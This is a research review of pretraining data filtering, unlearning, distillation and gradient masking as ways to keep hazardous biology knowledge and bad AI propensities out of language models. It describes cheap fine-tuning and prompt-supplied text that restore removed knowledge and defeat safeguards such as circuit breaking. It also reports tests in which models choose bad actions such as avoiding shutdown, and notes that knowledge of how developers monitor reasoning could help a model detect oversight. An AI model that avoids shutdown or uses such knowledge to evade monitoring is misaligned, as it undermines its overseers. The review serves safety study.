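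Murata and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by comparing GUDA with retrained models, and they also used retrained models to show that ReTrack works better than ESD. Zhang and colleagues and Miao and colleagues likewise used retrained models to show that their tests work. Such a method saves compute later, when someone applies it to a model that is too large to retrain, but its accuracy on that model is an extrapolation. It would be worth retraining a few models at the largest practical size, because researchers could use the same ones to check unlearning, attribution and any test meant to replace retraining.

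Planted data can partly stand in for retraining the largest models. As with spiked benchmark questions, a developer could add a random half of 2,000 invented facts to the training data and leave out the rest. After training, it would try to make the model unlearn the included facts, then compare the model's answers about both groups. This tests the unlearning method on isolated facts, but it can't show whether the method would remove a real topic that thousands of other documents also discuss.

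## Is a model that never saw dangerous data safe?

Several research groups have removed a whole topic from a pretraining corpus and trained new language models on the rest. The retrained reference therefore exists for models of moderate size, and researchers can test how safe it is. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with weapons-related biology filtered out and others without filtering.

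### Filtering a corpus for one topic

Their filter has two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the topic. A program looks for these terms in every document in the corpus and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of documents pass at this point.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates whether each one covers the unwanted topic or only ordinary biology.

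The classifier used 0.83% as much compute as training the model. One version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every document that the word list flags, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in the final stage. A weaker version adds the classifier in the final stage and removes 5.0% of documents there. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so their training repeated some of the retained text.

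O'Brien and colleagues tested the result with the biology questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Some of these questions are easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. So they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a separate test on 1,076 of the original questions, they hid the options and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer.

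The filtered models did no better than chance when the answer options were hidden. When the options were shown, these models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. Filtering did not appear to reduce ability in other academic subjects, common sense or reading.

O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the original questions, where guessing gives 25%, so the filter only had to keep out a modest amount of knowledge. A larger model might also infer more of the missing topic from the remaining text.

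The evidence so far suggests that filtering training data sets larger models back more. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual tokens about medicine rather than whole documents, so that mostly harmless pages could stay in the corpus. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the 1/7,000 became about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster at medicine than the filtered ones did.

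### How much training brings the topic back

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned their models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed topic. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't restore the filtered models' knowledge of the topic, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

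In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that such an attack takes about ten chip-hours of compute, which costs about $50. They say the 305 million tokens are enough to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say only that the models resisted that amount of training. But even if full recovery took ten times as much training, the compute would cost only about $500.

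O'Brien and colleagues answer that good data may be harder to get than compute. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, even though they are fairly harmless. Someone who wanted a hazardous dataset would need expert help to write or collect it. This is a reasonable argument for topics where the important documents are rare or secret, though nobody has measured how good the data would have to be.

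The argument fails when the data are public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein sequence models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, leaving viral proteins out of the training data for some. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger models, but hardly changed their predictions for other proteins. Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. This took more compute for larger models, but cost less than $80 even for the largest. These tests measure skill at prediction, not the ability to cause harm, and each model had only one seed.

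### When the user supplies the missing text

A model can also use information in its prompt that it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Non-experts would find these hard to answer without the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and text in the prompt.

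Bogen and colleagues had predicted this weakness for any perfectly retrained model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find a passage, the user could have found it without the model. That is true of a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the model explains a passage the user can't follow, or connects several passages the user wouldn't have thought to combine.

The same property can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train one filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a database on the sensitive topic.

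### Copying a filtered model

Filtering requires deciding whether to keep each document in the corpus. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) sought the same resistance with far fewer labels. Their gold standard is an "oracle", a model trained from scratch on the same data with the unwanted material perfectly filtered out.

The researchers first tested whether copying an oracle's outputs is enough to remove a capability. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an oracle on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A model that started from random weights and copied the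 same outputs learned Korean at about the oracle's speed. They found the same pattern with arithmetic, where the goal was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

So the original weights still contain something useful for relearning, even when the model's outputs match the reference almost perfectly. Training a new model from random weights to copy those outputs gets rid of it. This process is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller and cheaper models.

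In practice there is no oracle to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore apply an ordinary unlearning method to the original model and use the result as the teacher. To save compute, they start the student from a damaged copy of the teacher instead of from random weights:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its strength. An $\alpha$ of 0 leaves the teacher unchanged. As $\alpha$ rises towards 1, less of the teacher remains, and repairing the student takes more training but leaves it more resistant. At the strongest settings, the student was as slow to relearn as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It needed 60% to 80% as much compute as retraining, and labels for only 0.01% of the data.

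The compute figure counts training steps, but each distillation step also runs the teacher. A forward pass takes about a third of the arithmetic of a training step, so the real share could be between 80% and 107%. The saving in labels is therefore more certain than the saving in compute.

The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a model that Google had already trained. Distillation made it more resistant to relearning hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but its general knowledge score fell by about 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, because they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. They also had no filtered version of Gemma, so they couldn't measure how close the student came to the gold standard.

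### When the filter misses documents

A model trained on filtered data can still learn from dangerous documents that the filter missed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of the relevant documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are relevant. A stricter filter would let less dangerous text through but remove more ordinary science.

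Their alternative, selective gradient masking, trains on all the documents but controls where the model stores what it learns. Before training, they set aside a small part of the network for the unwanted topic. They then divide the data into three groups:

- Documents that are clearly about the topic change only the set-aside part.
- For documents that are clearly about something else, that part is switched off, so the model learns to work without it.
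- Uncertain documents can change the whole network.

After training, they set all the weights in the set-aside part to zero.

The method can beat filtering because it offers some protection against documents that nobody has labelled. Once labelled examples have taught the set-aside part of the model to handle the topic, an unlabelled document on the same topic mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how much such documents would change the weights. With filtering, the model learns from a missed document as it would from any other.

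They measured the difference with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the topic to remove. In one test, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. The finished model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 tokens of Spanish, about 0.7% of the amount of unlabeled Spanish. This share fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

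Filtering would still be the better choice if the labels were perfect, and gradient masking is meant to come close to that result when they aren't. In Triantafillou and colleagues' terms, filtering with imperfect labels produces a model trained without the *listed* documents, when the developer wanted one trained without *any* document on the topic.

Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, using the encyclopedia's own topic labels. They compared gradient masking with a filter that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. At the same performance on other subjects, gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It slowed general learning by the equivalent of 5% or 6% of the compute. It had no real advantage in resisting fine-tuning. With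 either gradient masking or the strict filter, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 85 million with the weaker filter.

### Suppressing a topic during pretraining

The methods above aim to approximate a model that never saw the topic. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) try to make a model that is even harder to teach the topic to. Like Rathi and Radford, they use medicine as a stand-in for dangerous data. They first remove the fifth of the corpus that a classifier rates as most medical. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them.

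The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal representation of a topic, ranked below filtering in this test.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
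| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, undoing DETER took about 20 times as much training as undoing filtering alone. DETER did little harm to other abilities, though the model became slightly worse at biology than the filtered one. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model with only one seed and changed some settings at the largest size, so the evidence that DETER has an advantage is stronger than the evidence that the advantage grows with size. On medical exam questions, DETER's advantage over token filtering also disappeared by the end of the fine-tuning.

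How ignorant a model was before fine-tuning did not reliably predict how long its ignorance would last. Glarou and Jaggi tested whether the ordinary steps and the suppression steps should share the optimizer's running statistics about past gradients. In a model with 224 million parameters, the loss on medical papers rose by 25.2 with shared statistics and by 8.1 with separate ones. But nearly all the extra loss disappeared within the first few fine-tuning steps. The model with shared statistics needed 2.5 times as many tokens as a model trained with filtering alone, while the one with separate statistics needed 3.4 times as many.

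### Why the figures for filtering disagree

The token counts in *Deep Ignorance* and *DETER* can't be compared directly because the studies use different measures. A direct comparison would make filtering look thousands of times stronger in *Deep Ignorance*.

| Topic removed | Parameters | What the researchers measured | Tokens | Share of pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion | Answers to specialist questions | 305 million, when the test ended | 0.06% |
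| Biology in Wikipedia | 254 million | Prediction of Wikipedia biology articles | 85 to 92 million | About 2.4% |
| Medicine | 1.03 billion | Prediction of medical papers | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |

The 305 million tokens are the length of a test, whereas the 0.10 million are the point at which a model crossed a threshold. That threshold is easy to reach in *DETER* because the unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, which are written in a different style from medical research papers. Any model that trains on such papers will quickly pick up their vocabulary and format, which improves its predictions even if it learns little medicine. Knowing the style helps much less with a specialist question about a particular fact.

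The Wikipedia experiment supports this explanation. Its models were smaller than the largest in *DETER*, but the filtered ones needed over 800 times as many tokens to recover because the unfiltered model they had to match had already been trained on Wikipedia's biology articles. The corpus contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, and catching up took about two-thirds of that amount.

The breadth of the topic probably matters too. Medicine overlaps with biology, nutrition and everyday life, so much of what helps a model predict a medical paper remains after filtering. Scale adds to the gap, since the largest model in *DETER* trained on about 20 billion tokens and the *Deep Ignorance* models on 550 billion. The measurements also differ, because Glarou and Jaggi report the fastest attack they found for each model, while O'Brien and colleagues average four.

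Comparisons within each study are more reliable. There is good evidence that filtering lasts longer than unlearning a finished model, and that suppression during pretraining can add to it. But DETER's factor of 20 can't be applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models. That would imply resistance to about 6 billion tokens (20 times 305 million), which no experiment has shown.

### When bad data help

Filtering out unwanted text can make a model harder to control. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% of the total.

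As expected, more toxic training data usually made the untreated models more toxic. But when Li and colleagues tried to make the models politer, the ones trained on more toxic data ended up less toxic. One of their methods is steering, which finds the direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity the other way as the model writes. Another is preference training, which rewards better answers over worse ones. The table gives toxicity scores for one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

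| Training data | No treatment | Preference training | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 38.9 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 27.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

Strong steering damaged the general ability of the model trained with 4chan text. Weak steering did little damage and still left it less toxic than the clean model under strong steering. With ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, the 4chan text helped only a little. The benefit for steering began to shrink once 4chan text exceeded 10% of the training data.

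Li and colleagues explain the result by how networks store concepts. A network has more concepts than neurons, so the directions that represent them have to overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

the overlap with its closest neighbour. A concept that appears rarely in training tends to share its direction with others, so pushing against it disturbs them too. In a toy network, entanglement fell as the researchers added more examples of a rare concept. In the language models, simple classifiers could also read toxicity more accurately from the internal activity when the training data had included 4chan.

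The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. With strong steering, attack prompts succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the other model. The test used only 200 prompts, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities, meaning tendencies such as being rude or going along with a harmful request. A specialist fact appears in few documents, and a model that hasn't seen them can't state it. But a model can be rude without knowing any rare facts, and it may have to recognise rudeness to avoid it.

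Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse medical questions even when medical tokens were removed from its training data. After the same refusal training, this model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it still answered ordinary ones. They think it had learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than telling polite text from toxic text made of the same words. However, filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer couldn't easily make one refuse questions about infections but answer those about the brain. The model filtered by whole documents did badly at refusal training, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

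Adding false information about a dangerous topic doesn't seem to help. O'Brien and colleagues mixed rewritten, incorrect biology text into the last stage of pretraining. This gave no clear improvement over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the models became better at guessing.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Pretraining data also contain many stories, articles and papers about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes a model behave badly. They used the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* and trained three more of the same size, at about 20,000 chip-hours each. They trained one on a corpus with most text about AI removed, and the other two on the full corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents. These documents showed AI systems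 behaving well under pressure in one model's data and behaving badly in the other's.

Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The synthetic documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not those in the other. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Model | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
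|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, so knowledge and propensities aren't entirely separate. But adding good examples helped far more, even though that model had also read all the usual stories about dangerous AI. Random guessing between two options would score 50%, so the scores of 45% and 51% may reflect little preference either way rather than a learned tendency to misbehave.

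After further training to follow instructions safely, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on *extra* stories about badly behaved AI also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that these stories may make bad behaviour easier to target in later training, which would fit the results from 4chan.

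These are small models, with one seed each, answering short questions about what they would do. The later training was also simpler than what leading developers use. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) suggests the effect can be fragile. In that study, researchers trained a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens about a charter of principles, then fine-tuned it on examples where following the charter and maximising profit led to the same action. Changing 2% of those examples to favour profit reversed the effect of the charter documents, although the model could still state the charter's motives when asked.

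There is still a case for removing some text about AI. Tice and colleagues mention detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model work out when someone is watching. Such descriptions give a model specific knowledge, as do published safety tests, which it might learn to recognise.

### Where the reference asks too little or too much

For a model with public weights, the retrained reference is too weak a target if the missing topic is cheap to teach. The protein models had never seen the viral sequences, yet restoring the lost performance cost less than $80. Whether such a model is safe to release depends on what it can do after someone has fine-tuned it or given it the relevant documents. A capability threshold applied after an attack measures this. DETER, and filtering combined with circuit breaking, show that developers can aim for more resistance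 than the reference has.

The reference is also too weak if the filter used to build it missed some dangerous data, because an unlearned model would then score better for keeping what the filter missed. And it is a poor target for good conduct, since a model that had never read about AI misbehaving still chose the bad action in 31% of cases, over three times as often as one that had also read good examples.

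Requiring a model to match one that never saw the dangerous data is too strict where exposure does no harm or even helps. A developer who applied this standard to toxic text would have to reject the model trained on 10% 4chan posts, although with weak steering it was less than half as toxic as the clean one. Strict filtering can also remove useful knowledge. Shilov and colleagues' strict filter had to discard medicine, chemistry and the environment as well as biology, to keep out the biology in articles on other subjects.

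A company that keeps its weights private and doesn't let users fine-tune the model may not need to make dangerous knowledge as hard to recover as it would be to teach the reference model. It can block dangerous answers instead. But someone who stole the weights could undo most safeguards added after training with little effort.

The reference is most useful for narrow factual knowledge in a model with public weights, when the important documents are few and hard for an attacker to replace. Filtering then removes knowledge that the model can't easily infer and most users can't supply. *Deep Ignorance* provides the best evidence for this case, though it tested harmless proxies on models much smaller than today's leading ones.
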